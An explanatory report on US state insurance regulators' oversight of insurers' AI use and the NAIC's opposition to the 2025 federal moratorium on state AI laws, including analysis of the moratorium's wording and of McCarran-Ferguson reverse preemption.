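# The National Association of Insurance Commissioners' opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws

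## How US states regulate insurers and their use of AI

In June 2025 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body in which US state insurance regulators agree on common standards, asked the Senate to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state artificial intelligence (AI) laws, or at least to exempt insurance from it. In December 2025 the NAIC objected again, first to a new moratorium proposal and then to an executive order by President Trump against state AI laws.

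The NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation*, an issue brief from March 2026, restates its opposition to preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law). The NAIC argues that preemption would weaken consumer protection and undercut the McCarran-Ferguson Act, the 1945 federal statute that leaves the regulation of insurance mainly to the states. The brief also claims that states are "already actively supervising AI use in a highly coordinated and consistent manner." How accurate that claim is depends on what state regulators do and what the NAIC can get them to do.

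### The NAIC and the state regulators

The United States has no general federal insurance regulator. An insurer needs a license from each state where it sells, and is supervised there by the state's insurance department, which is led by a commissioner (called a director or superintendent in some states). The chief regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories govern the NAIC, whose staff support their work and represent their collective views. This arrangement can produce uniformity. In a speech that the NAIC published as *The Power of Innovation to Drive Change* (2026), its president, Scott White of Virginia, recalled how a wave of insurer failures led the states to adopt shared capital rules and an accreditation program in the early 1990s.

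The NAIC cannot make law. Its main instrument is the model law, a draft that a state may enact, amend or ignore. States harmonize their insurance laws largely by adopting these drafts, as Ross (2026) explains in *NAIC summer 2026*. A model bulletin is a weaker instrument, a draft notice to insurers explaining how a state's insurance department interprets the statutes it already enforces. A commissioner can issue one without a vote of the legislature. Neither a model law nor a model bulletin binds anyone until a state acts, and even then a bulletin creates no duty that the state's existing law does not support.

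Rate review is the part of a regulator's job most directly related to AI. An insurer files its proposed prices with the state insurance department, which examines them and the models behind them. Under the standard in most states, rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Depending on the state and line of business, the insurer may have to wait for approval, or it may start charging the prices and the department may object later. The law allows insurers to charge people different prices when their expected claims costs differ, so a driver with three crashes can pay more than a driver with none, but it forbids different prices for people with the same expected costs. States also bar insurers from using some factors, commonly race, even if those factors predict claims costs.

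State insurance departments examine companies as well as prices. In a market conduct examination, staff review how an insurer sells policies, handles claims and answers complaints. In a solvency examination, they check whether the insurer will have the money to pay claims. The statutes behind these powers mostly predate AI, but the NAIC argues that this does not matter because the same duties apply whether an employee, an algorithm or an outside vendor makes the decision.

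### Where insurers use AI

Between 2021 and 2025 the NAIC surveyed insurers in four lines of business, nearly all of them above a minimum size. Between nine and 16 states took part in each survey. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) compares the results. The percentages below are the shares of responding companies that were using, planning to use or exploring AI. Underwriting is the decision whether to cover an applicant and on what terms. A dash means there is no comparable figure for that use.

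| Line | Survey year | Insurers | Any use | Claims | Underwriting | Rating or pricing | Fraud detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private auto | 2021 | 193 | 88% | 80% | 31% | 40% | 58% |
| Homeowners | 2023 | 194 | 70% | 60% | 62% | 46% | 55% |
| Life | 2023 | 161 | 58% | – | 75% | 40% | – |
| Health | 2025 | 93 | 84% | 54% | – | 63% | 65% |

The auto survey is five years old. The life and health surveys counted generalized linear models, a statistical technique insurers have used in pricing for decades, as machine learning. The life figures are also inconsistent, since 94 companies reported any use but 121 are listed under underwriting, which is impossible if both figures cover the same group.

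The figures for health insurers also differ. Hilton (2025), in *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules*, reported 92%, combining the 83% already using AI with the 9% planning or exploring its use. The table's 84% is 78 of 93 companies, so it probably counts only current users.

In claims and fraud work, the software mostly assists staff. Nearly half of the auto insurers already used it to inform adjusters, the employees who assess claims. Insurers also use it to evaluate images of damage and pick out claims to investigate. Policyholders have sued over the use of algorithms in claims. In a class action, Black policyholders allege that State Farm's algorithms produced racial disparities in how it processed claims. A suit against Cigna followed a report that an algorithm was rejecting claims without a physician's review.

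### From principles to examinations

The NAIC first adopted principles for AI in August 2020, covering fairness and ethics, accountability, compliance, transparency, and security and robustness. These principles are high-level, and the Model Bulletin of December 2023 turned them into guidance companies could act on.

A regulator who issues the Bulletin expects each insurer to write and maintain a program for governing its AI systems. The program should reduce the risk of an "adverse consumer outcome", which the Bulletin defines as a decision that harms a consumer in a way that violates standards the regulator already enforces. A price increase that is lawful under the rating statute is therefore not an adverse outcome, however the insurer arrived at it.

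Senior management oversees the program and is accountable for it to the board or a board committee. The program covers every stage of a policy, from product design and marketing to claims. The insurer should have a process for telling affected consumers that it uses AI systems. It should also keep records, including those on outside vendors' models and data, because examiners may ask for them. The Bulletin sets no measurable standard and states that it does not aim to prescribe specific practices or documents. Cole and colleagues would like future guidance to specify how often an insurer should test a model and what minimum tests of fairness and accuracy it should run.

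In March 2025, Hilton counted 23 states and the District of Columbia that had issued the Bulletin. Cole and colleagues reported the same total in August 2025, counting the District as one of 24 states. Fifteen of the 24 had issued it in the first half of 2024, and after Wisconsin did so in March 2025, no others followed for a while. The latest count, from Ross in August 2026, is "at least half" of the states.

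Figures close to 30 probably include states with rules of their own. Cole and colleagues reach 28 by adding New York, which issued separate guidance, and California, Colorado and Texas, which passed statutes. Some of these rules are stricter than the Bulletin. In California, only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional may decide that care is not medically necessary. Colorado requires life insurers that use outside consumer data to check their models for racial discrimination and correct any they find.

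The NAIC then created the *AI Systems Evaluation Regulator Tool*, a set of questions for examining how individual companies use AI. It has four optional parts. Exhibit A measures how much AI a company uses, B covers governance, C covers the details of high-risk models, and D covers the data those models use. A regulator can start with A and use the other parts only if the answers justify it.

Twelve states began the NAIC's AI evaluation pilot in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Hilton had reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that ten insurers would take part, but the pilot turned out larger. According to NAIC minutes (2026), most of the states chose between one and ten companies each, and two chose more than ten. The states picked fewer health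 insurers than property or life insurers, although the lawsuits have centered on health insurers.

Some departments used the questions in examinations they had already planned, and others sent them out as a separate questionnaire. Regulators soon found that some questions and definitions needed clarifying. By summer the NAIC's tool had a new name, the *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*. According to a summary of changes, the revised draft explicitly asks for an inventory of models and adds questions on explainability and on how a company oversees third-party models. It also lets a regulator ask the company to set and disclose its own threshold for which models are material enough to report. This limits the reporting burden but gives insurers some say over what regulators see first.

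The goal is to adopt a final version of the supplement at the Fall National Meeting, according to August minutes from the NAIC (2026). The NAIC's *2026 Fall National Meeting* (2026) agenda scheduled the meeting for November in Dallas. Adoption would make the supplement a standard resource for examiners, but states would not have to use it.

The remaining gap is in oversight of vendors, because insurers buy many of their models and state insurance law reaches insurers much more easily than the companies that build the software. In the surveys, about 16% of homeowners insurers and 12% of health insurers said they used third-party data or models under contracts that limit what regulators can see. The NAIC's spring 2026 meeting included discussion of a proposed registry of vendors that supply AI models and data to insurers, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. In August, White still listed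 the vendor framework as work in progress.

### How well the states supervise AI

The NAIC's claim is stronger about existing law than about how regulators actually scrutinize insurers' use of AI. A state that never issued the Bulletin still bans unfair discrimination, and its commissioner can still examine an insurer. But in a March 2026 speech, which the NAIC published as *Evolving Marketplace, Continued State Leadership* (2026), White told fellow commissioners that the evaluation tool would give them "for the first time" a structured, consistent way to understand how insurers were using AI. The brief that described supervision as "highly coordinated and consistent" appeared the same month. If White was right, regulators had no such method in 2025, when the NAIC was asking Congress to leave regulation of insurers' AI to them. The brief cites principles, surveys, guidance and a pilot, but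 no enforcement action against an insurer over AI.

The NAIC has also described the Bulletin's legal force imprecisely. In its 2025 letters to Congress, it described the Bulletin as "requiring" insurers to have governance programs. The March 2026 brief more accurately calls it "interpretive guidance". Hilton (2026), in *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*, goes further and writes that the Bulletin "carries no authority." That is a little too strong, since an insurer that ignores the Bulletin may still be breaking the statutes it is based on and will have no records to show an examiner. But to punish the insurer, a department would generally have to cite one of those statutes.

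At the NAIC's spring meeting in March 2025, two months before the House of Representatives passed the ten-year moratorium, Peter Kochenburger, a law professor who speaks for consumers at the NAIC, complained that five years of work on AI had not given consumers a single specific right. Michael Humphreys, the Pennsylvania commissioner, agreed that regulators had to move faster. Hilton quotes him as saying that state legislatures were already writing AI laws that differed from one another, and that regulators "had better start doing something" if they wanted to keep arguing against a federal floor or ceiling.

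### The dispute over a model law

The NAIC's working group on AI asked for comments on a possible model law in May 2025 and spent most of its August meeting hearing them, according to Mondaq's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group*. *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers* (Hilton, 2025) reported that regulators were divided by the end of September. Michael Conway of Colorado wanted binding rules and warned that other state and federal regulators would move in if insurance commissioners did not act. Doug Ommen of Iowa thought a model law was premature. He did not deny that legal action was needed, but he wanted regulators to use the Bulletin and the evaluation tool to find out what insurers were doing before writing rules.

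Ommen's plan to learn first and make rules later makes sense if the learning eventually ends. Kochenburger doubted that it would, because AI changes so quickly that people could always call a rule premature.

Insurers have mostly favored waiting before regulators add requirements. Brian Bayerle, chief actuary of the American Council of Life Insurers, asked regulators to assess how well the Bulletin works before considering more. David Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association praised the Bulletin for relying on established standards, and wanted assurance that companies' answers to the evaluation tool would stay confidential. Trade associations also opposed a draft model act from the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an organization of state lawmakers separate from the NAIC. The draft would require a qualified human to make any decision to deny a claim.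 The associations also called it "premature" and objected to applying a single rule to very different kinds of AI and insurance.

Conway answers the industry by pointing to Colorado's experience. A 2021 law there gave the insurance commissioner authority over insurers' use of AI, though the industry initially resisted it. When the state passed a comprehensive AI law in 2026 that gives the attorney general broad authority, legislators exempted insurance because the commissioner already regulated it. Conway told Ross in August 2026 that insurers were by then "exceptionally happy" with the 2021 law because it spared them a second, unfamiliar regulator. He argued that without a model law, "somebody else will fill that void" in other states.

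Conway is not a neutral source, and one state's bargain is weak evidence of how Congress would act. Colorado granted the exemption because its commissioner could point to a statute and binding rules under it, whereas a commissioner with only the Bulletin could point only to guidance. When Conway spoke, the NAIC had still not adopted a model law on AI.

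## The ten-year moratorium and the June 2025 letter

The ban that the NAIC asked the Senate to drop was a small part of H.R. 1, the tax and spending bill known as the One Big Beautiful Bill. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, 2025. Section 43201 would have given the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. Subsection (c), which did not mention insurance, would have stopped states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI.

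### What the House passed

The House text, reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), covered any state law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce." States could still have passed such laws, but Maria Cantwell (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, doubted in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that they would pass laws they could not enforce.

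The bill used a 2020 statute's definition of artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives people have set. It defined an AI model as a software component that applies this technology, and an AI system as any tool or data system that runs even partly on it. The widest term, "automated decision system", meant a computational process, derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence", whose simplified output, such as a score, materially influences or replaces a human decision.

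There were two ways for a state law to escape the ban. A state could enforce any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty. The House added this exception shortly before the vote, partly to protect laws against child sexual abuse material, a committee spokesperson told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Disapproving an insurer's prices is not a criminal penalty, so the exception would have done little for insurance departments. The other route was a list of conditions:

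- The law's primary purpose and effect is to make AI easier to deploy, either by removing legal obstacles or by streamlining procedures such as licensing.
- The law puts no substantive requirement on the covered systems, such as a rule on design, performance, data handling or documentation. There are two exceptions: requirements imposed under federal law, and requirements under a generally applicable law that are "imposed in the same manner" on other models and systems with comparable functions.
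- Any fee or bond is reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable systems.

The word "and" joins these conditions. *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech* (Brody, 2025) argued that a court reading the text literally would therefore require a law to meet all of them. Almost none could, because a law would have to both favor AI and treat it like everything else. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) treated the conditions as separate exceptions, so that a general consumer protection law could survive without promoting AI.

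Representative Jay Obernolte of California, one of the moratorium's main defenders, also told colleagues that states could still apply consumer protection laws that did not target AI. This reading fits the bill's purpose better, since under Brody's reading the clause about general laws would hardly ever apply. But Brody's reading is closer to the bill's wording, and the drafters had used the same "and" in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025). Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, told The Markup (2025) that it was reasonable to think state privacy law would survive but risky to count on courts agreeing.

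### What supporters wanted

Supporters wanted one national market for AI. The technology trade group NetChoice complained that state legislatures had proposed more than 1,000 AI bills that year and warned that the patchwork would hold American companies back in competition with China. DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) reports that Obernolte and Laurel Lee of Florida argued in the House committee that small companies, unlike big ones, could not cope with 50 sets of rules. Obernolte hoped the ban would not have to last the full ten years. Frazier and Thierer pointed to the 1990s, when Congress displaced some state rules on telecommunications and internet taxes without writing a federal regime to replace them.

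These arguments are weaker for insurance than for software. Even under the moratorium, an insurer selling in 30 states would have answered to 30 insurance departments. The moratorium could have spared it the real burden of differing AI rules, but would not have created a national insurance market.

### Whether the bill reached ordinary statistics

The NAIC wrote to the leaders of the Senate and its Commerce Committee on June 4, according to *NAIC Opposes Federal Moratorium on AI Regulation in Insurance Sector* (2025). Its officers first objected that the bill defined AI too broadly. They said the definition could cover calculations, simulations and forecasts in "millions if not hundreds of millions of Excel spreadsheets", along with other software insurers use every day. Regulators might then be unable to respond to new risks even where no one was using AI in the ordinary sense.

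Suppose a homeowners insurer uses conventional regression to analyze ten years of claims and finds that houses with roofs more than 20 years old cost 25% more to insure. It multiplies the price for those houses by 1.25, so a $1,200 policy rises to $1,500, and files the model with the state insurance department.

The regression is a computational process derived from statistical modeling. The factor of 1.25 is a simplified output that materially influences a decision because it sets the price. If the insurer uses the model in several states or bought it from an out-of-state vendor, the model has very likely entered interstate commerce. It is therefore an automated decision system under the bill, even though an actuary could have built it in 1995.

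The NAIC was right about pricing models, but its point about spreadsheets is less precise. A spreadsheet that calculates the 1.25 influences a decision, but one that only adds up last year's premiums may not. The NAIC also blamed the definition of "artificial intelligence", although the wording that most clearly covers regression is in the definition of "automated decision system". A footnote in the letter quoted the committee's earlier definition of an AI system, which included "software" and "application", words the House had since removed. This error doesn't affect the example, because the definition of an automated decision system had not changed. The law firm Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025) also says that definition would likely affect insurance oversight.

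### Whether regulators would have lost their review of models

Even if a model met the definition, the ban applied only to state laws that "regulate" it, and the bill did not define that word. A statute against excessive rates regulates prices. But if the department rejects the 1.25 because the claims data do not support it, the insurer could argue that the department is regulating the model. Brody would agree, since he thinks any general law regulates a system once someone applies it to that system. Frazier and Thierer thought courts might read an ambiguous ban more narrowly, because courts often presume that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers.

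The NAIC's second argument was that the moratorium could disrupt regulators' review of models used in pricing, underwriting and claims, including the checks that keep premiums from being excessive or inadequate. If the ban did apply to such checks, they would survive only if an exception covered them. On Brody's reading, the exceptions would not exempt the rate statute, because the statute's purpose is not to promote AI.

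On the supporters' reading, the rate statute would probably survive because it is generally applicable. The department would apply the same standard if an actuary had worked out the 1.25 by hand from printed tables. Brody also objected that the bill compares AI with systems that are neither AI nor automated decision systems, and those terms cover so much computing that there may be nothing left to compare AI with. This would have been less of a problem for insurance than for most industries, because insurers priced policies on paper for a long time. But some of a regulator's questions, such as how the insurer tested its predictions on new data, make sense only for statistical models, so a rule requiring insurers to document those tests has no obvious paper equivalent.

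The table applies the supporters' more generous reading to several kinds of insurance rule. The results are judgments based on the wording, since no court ever interpreted it.

| State rule | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory | Survives | The standard is the same however the insurer sets its prices |
| Ban on using race in pricing | Survives | It applies to prices set by people as well as by models |
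| General duties in handling claims | Survive | They apply equally to an adjuster working without software |
| Special documentation for predictive models | Doubtful | Few comparable systems fall outside the bill's definitions |
| A governance program for AI, as in the NAIC's Model Bulletin | Unenforceable as a separate duty | It applies only to AI |
| Colorado's requirement that life insurers test certain models for racial discrimination | Unenforceable | It puts a special duty on models that use outside consumer data |

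California's rule that only a qualified health professional may find care medically unnecessary is harder to classify. Because it governs who makes the decision, it can apply to every denial, but an insurer could object that it stops software from doing a job that software can do.

The letter did not mention any of the bill's exceptions. This is its most serious omission, because the bill's defenders could cite the exception for general laws to answer the claim that regulators would lose their existing powers over prices. The NAIC could have replied that this exception was badly worded and that no one could rely on it.

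The NAIC had a stronger argument about future rules. It warned that the ban would limit regulators' ability to adapt their rules as insurers used more AI. Frazier and Thierer answered that states could write technology-neutral laws. They suggested that a state could strengthen its discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems" used by lenders, instead of passing a law on AI-driven discrimination in lending. But the House text restricted laws on automated decision systems as well as laws on AI, so the ban could have blocked their suggested law too. Even if the supporters were right about existing law, a commissioner who found a new problem specific to predictive models would have had trouble writing a rule for it before 2035.

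### Whether legal doubt would have hurt insurers

The NAIC's third argument was that uncertainty about which rules applied would delay insurers' decisions and investments, as well as consumer protections. In a footnote, the NAIC attributed part of this uncertainty to a possible court challenge under the McCarran-Ferguson Act.

The letter gave no estimate of the cost and no example of an insurer putting off an investment. Still, lawyers would have had plenty to dispute in the moratorium's wording. Brody expected five to ten years of litigation, which could have taken up most of the moratorium, even if courts eventually narrowed the ban. DLA Piper noted that it was also unclear whether states could investigate conduct from the ten-year period once it ended. An insurer that stopped testing its models in 2025 might have had to defend that choice in 2035. A cautious insurer would probably have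 kept its controls and gained little from the moratorium.

Uncertainty is a better argument against this bill than against preemption in general, because Congress could have removed much of it by stating plainly that it meant to override state insurance law, or by exempting insurance, the only one of the two options the NAIC would have welcomed.

### What the NAIC asked for

The NAIC urged the Senate to reject the moratorium language "or explicitly carve out" (exempt) state regulation of AI in the insurance business. The NAIC was therefore prepared to accept a moratorium on other state AI laws if insurance regulators could keep theirs.

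In its letter, the NAIC suggested exempting state regulation of insurers' AI from the moratorium, as Araullo (2025) correctly reported in *Insurance commissioners urge senate to reconsider proposed state AI rules*. A summary by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, carried on the blog InsureReinsure, wrongly said that the NAIC wanted the Senate to reject both the moratorium and "any attempt" to carve out such regulation. The sentence after the NAIC's request begins with "Instead" and calls for cooperation between federal and state regulators, which may have caused the confusion.

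### The other opponents

By the time the NAIC wrote, 40 state attorneys general had asked Congress to drop the moratorium. NASAA (2025), the association of state securities regulators, had objected on May 16 and argued that the provision broke the Senate's budget rules. It repeated its objections in June after the Senate released its own version. MeriTalk reported that more than 260 state lawmakers signed a letter against the moratorium.

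Several insurance groups also opposed the moratorium. NCOIL, the organization of state insurance legislators, said in mid-June that it would "wrongly curtail" lawmakers' ability to make policy. The National Association of Professional Insurance Agents (PIA) wrote to Senate leaders on June 16. PIA (2025) defended state regulation by citing the McCarran-Ferguson Act and regulators' local expertise. Like the NAIC, PIA asked them to eliminate the moratorium or exempt insurance.

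The American InsurTech Council, a trade group for insurance technology, said it "strongly opposes" the moratorium and warned of a "dangerous vacuum in oversight". It had separately proposed that insurers certify every year that their AI systems comply with state insurance law. The headline of Insurance Journal's *Insurance Industry Rejects Proposed Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025) overstates the industry's opposition, since the article quotes agents and the Council but none of the large insurers' trade associations.

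### The Senate's version

Republicans were passing H.R. 1 through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve a bill by simple majority. Under the Senate's Byrd Rule, reconciliation bills may not include provisions that have little to do with the budget. A ban on enforcing state laws was clearly open to challenge under that rule. Obernolte argued that the ban was a necessary condition of the $500 million in spending on federal computer systems.

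On June 5, the day after the NAIC's letter, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz released a version tied to federal broadband grants. A state that enforced laws in violation of the moratorium would not receive money from the program. The text, reprinted in TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), kept the House's definition of an automated decision system and had no insurance carve-out. It relaxed the exception for general laws, so that a requirement only had to come from a generally applicable law, "such as a body of common law", without any comparison to non-AI systems. That would have weakened the homeowners insurer's case against the rate statute. But the text kept the troublesome "and", and rules written specifically for AI remained exposed to the moratorium.

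People disagreed about how much choice the states would have. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, argued that the June 5 text bound every state, including those that turned down the new money. After the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, raised concerns, Cruz tied the ban more clearly to the funding. Mintz's *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz’s Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium* (2025) reports that the parliamentarian then approved the revised version.

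The revised version offered states a share of $500 million in new grants. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, warned that a state that accepted the money and later broke the conditions could also lose its share of the $42.45 billion that the broadband program had already committed. They thought private parties could probably sue to enforce the ban. If so, an insurer could have sued to stop a commissioner from enforcing an AI rule, without waiting for the Department of Commerce to act. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a funding condition also raises a different question than the House's outright ban.

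### The compromise and the vote

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had opposed the moratorium partly because her state had a law protecting artists' voices and images from AI copies. On June 29 she and Cruz announced a compromise. It cut the moratorium to five years and listed laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and rights to a person's name, likeness or voice among the general laws that states could keep enforcing.

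However, the compromise added a condition that even these laws could not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, concluded that the compromise would probably fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about, since a law against AI copies of voices falls mostly on AI companies. The same wording would have made trouble for insurance regulators. An insurer could have argued that a department's demand for evidence about a pricing model was a disproportionate burden, even when the department was acting under a general rate law. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, defended the deal in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* as a clarification of which general laws were safe. More than 130 organizations opposed the deal.

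Blackburn abandoned the compromise within about a day, saying the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." She then joined Cantwell, Democrat Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins in offering an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 early on July 1, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting no, as Inside Privacy reported.

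The 99-1 Senate vote overstates the opposition to preemption. Cruz, who had spent weeks trying to save the moratorium, voted to strike it once the deal had collapsed. Microsoft, Meta and White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks had also supported it until the end, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

### Did the NAIC's letter matter?

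In September 2025 the four NAIC officers who had signed the letter published *Stopping federal moratorium empowers states to continue robust, tailored AI oversight* in Route Fifty. They wrote that the NAIC's "swift action", including its letter, had "helped defeat the AI moratorium". They also claimed that the ban would have left consumers "completely unprotected", which is wrong because federal law and state criminal law would still have applied.

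There is little sign that the letter changed much, though the claim to have helped is modest enough to be hard to disprove. The officers themselves wrote of a "mountain of concerns" from others. The Senate's June 5 text and the compromise both lacked the carve-out the NAIC had asked for. Cruz loosened the exception for general laws, but he published that change a day after the letter, probably too soon for it to have been a response. Cantwell was one of the four senators the NAIC wrote to, but her four-page summary of the state laws at risk listed no insurance rules.

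Senators' reported reasons for opposing the ban also mostly concerned matters other than insurance. Blackburn talked about children and artists. Axios (2025) reported that Republican opponents thought their states had valuable AI rules and disliked the threat to broadband grants. Gross (2025), in *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*, described falling support for the ban among lawmakers, state officials and advocacy groups, but did not single out insurance regulators.

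The NAIC's letter may have made it easier for some Republicans to oppose the moratorium, mainly because its signatories included the commissioners of North Dakota and Utah. Both states have Republican senators, so the ban's supporters could not easily dismiss the letter as a Democratic complaint. But the Senate would very probably have removed the ban without the letter, since 40 attorneys general and hundreds of state lawmakers opposed it and Blackburn was no longer willing to accept a deal.

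## The legal argument from the McCarran-Ferguson Act

In footnote 5 of its June 2025 letter, the NAIC argued that the moratorium might not bind insurance regulators, though it assumed in most of the letter that it would. If the moratorium conflicted with state laws on insurers' use of AI, the NAIC wrote, those laws would "reverse preempt" it and remain in effect. This argument comes from the McCarran-Ferguson Act and is probably right about the text the House passed. It is much weaker against a condition on federal grants, and it fails if Congress mentions insurance in the bill.

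### Why Congress passed the Act

In *Paul v. Virginia* (1869), the Supreme Court said that issuing an insurance policy was not a transaction of commerce. That put insurance largely beyond Congress's power over interstate commerce, and for 75 years the states regulated it almost alone. In 1944, in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association*, the Court held for the first time that an insurer doing business across state lines engages in interstate commerce. It also applied the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, to insurers, although the act does not mention them. After that decision, any other broadly worded federal law might also apply to insurance and interfere with state regulation in ways Congress had never considered.

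Congress passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act the following March. The NAIC's *McCarran-Ferguson Act* (2024) says that the NAIC proposed the bill. The Supreme Court has described the Act a little less strongly, as "based in large part on the NAIC bill." The NAIC has continued to defend the Act in court and filed briefs in all four of the Supreme Court cases most relevant here.

The key sentence is section 1012(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. It provides that "no Act of Congress shall be construed to invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state law enacted "for the purpose of regulating the business of insurance", unless the federal act "specifically relates to the business of insurance." Federal law normally prevails over a conflicting state law. Here the state law prevails, which is why lawyers call the effect reverse preemption. A court has to answer three questions:

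1. Does the federal statute specifically relate to the business of insurance?
2. Did the state enact its law to regulate the business of insurance?
3. Would the federal statute invalidate, impair or supersede the state law?

The state wins if the answers are no, yes and yes.

### What the Supreme Court has decided

The leading case on the first question is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Barnett Bank of Marion County, N. A. v. Nelson* (1996). A 1916 federal statute let national banks sell insurance in towns of up to 5,000 people, while a 1974 Florida law barred most banks, including Barnett, from selling most kinds of insurance. The justices held unanimously that the federal statute specifically related to insurance and therefore preempted Florida's law. A specific reference to insurance was enough, because it would alert interested parties and make Congress likely to think about the consequences.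 The statute met this test even though it also concerned banking and did not expressly preempt state law. The NAIC describes a slightly stricter rule, under which Congress must mention insurance and also state that the bill applies to it.

*Department of Treasury v. Fabe* (1993) concerned the second question. After an Ohio insurer failed, the federal government claimed more than $10.7 million from it. Federal law ranked the government's claim first, but Ohio law ranked it fifth, behind policyholders' claims. The U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold Ohio's ranking as far as it protected policyholders and paid for the liquidation. The Court rejected Ohio's preference for employees and general creditors over the government because that preference's connection to the aim of insurance was "too tenuous". The majority said a state law qualifies if its "end, intention, or aim" is to adjust,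 manage or control the business of insurance.

This is broader than the test the Court uses for insurers' antitrust exemption, which comes from a different clause of section 1012(b). In *Union Labor Life Insurance Co. v. Pireno* (1982), an insurer had asked a committee of chiropractors to judge whether other chiropractors' treatments were necessary and their fees reasonable. The Court considered whether this arrangement spread policyholders' risk, was integral to the relationship between insurer and policyholder, and stayed within the insurance industry. The arrangement met none of these criteria, so antitrust law applied. *Fabe* held that the clause protecting state laws is "not so narrowly circumscribed."

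The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Humana Inc. v. Forsyth* (1999) on the third question. Patients whose insurance covered 80% of their hospital charges alleged that the hospital was secretly giving the insurer discounts. On a $5,000 bill, the patient might pay $1,000 and the insurer only $550. A 20% share of that $1,550 total would have been $310. The patients sued under a federal racketeering statute that allows triple damages, and the insurer replied that Congress had left insurance to the states.

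The Court unanimously let the suit proceed. Citing the NAIC's brief, it held that a general federal law can apply to insurers if it does not directly conflict with state regulation, frustrate a declared state policy or interfere with a state's administrative regime. Nevada also prohibited the alleged fraud, so the federal suit supported state policy. The McCarran-Ferguson Act therefore does not exempt insurance from all general federal laws.

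### Footnote 5 and the moratorium

The House moratorium did not mention insurance, so it did not specifically relate to the business of insurance. State laws written for insurers, such as rate statutes, were enacted to regulate that business. Under *Humana*, to "invalidate" a law ordinarily means to make it ineffective without providing a replacement. A ten-year ban on enforcement, with no federal rules to replace the state ones, comes very close to that definition. Even if a court decided that the ban did not invalidate state law, it would clearly interfere with a state's administrative regime.

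Suppose the commissioner uses the rate statute to reject the homeowners insurer's 25% surcharge on houses with old roofs, and the insurer sues, citing the moratorium. The rate statute would prevail because it is insurance regulation, so the commissioner would not have to argue about whether the department was "regulating" a model or whether the bill's exceptions applied. The same reasoning would probably save Colorado's rule requiring life insurers to test certain models for racial discrimination, which none of the bill's exceptions would have protected. Kathleen Birrane (2025), in *What Trump Order Limiting State AI Regs Means For Insurers*, put the 2021 Colorado law behind that rule "well within the scope of McCarran-Ferguson." Birrane, a former Maryland insurance commissioner now at the law firm DLA Piper, was the main drafter of the NAIC's Model Bulletin.

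An insurer could answer that the Act exists to prevent what *Barnett Bank* called "inadvertent federal intrusion", and that the Senate could hardly have affected insurance regulation inadvertently after the NAIC had warned it by letter. But the first question is what the federal statute relates to, and the Court in *Barnett Bank* looked for references to insurance in the legislation itself. A warning letter that Congress ignored would be weak evidence that the statute relates to insurance.

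If footnote 5 is right, though, much of the rest of the letter is wrong, because regulators would have kept their power to review insurers' models. The remaining harm would have been what the NAIC called "a state of legal ambiguity" until the courts ruled. Lawyers often argue in the alternative, and the NAIC wrote only that the moratorium "could" disrupt reviews, so the letter doesn't quite contradict itself. But a senator who skipped the footnotes would have gotten an exaggerated idea of the danger.

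Courts could have taken years to resolve the ambiguity. The Supreme Court decided *Fabe* seven years after an Ohio court declared the insurer insolvent, and four justices dissented. It decided *Barnett Bank* about two and a half years after the bank bought an insurance agency, reversing two lower courts that had sided with Florida. In the meantime, an insurer that disliked a state's AI rule would have had a plausible argument for not complying. The carve-out would have spared commissioners that litigation, so they had good reason to ask for it even if they expected to win in court.

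### Bulletins, vendors and general AI laws

Section 1012(b) protects a "law enacted by any State", but most states that have issued AI guidance for insurers did so in a bulletin. A bulletin is a commissioner's notice, which may not count as an enacted law, and none of the four cases settles the point. Birrane answers that the Model Bulletin draws its authority from state insurance statutes, which do qualify. Carlton Fields' *AI Executive Order Calls for Changes* argues that because the bulletins cite laws that are not specific to AI, states could argue that a federal ban on AI regulation does not cover them in the first place.

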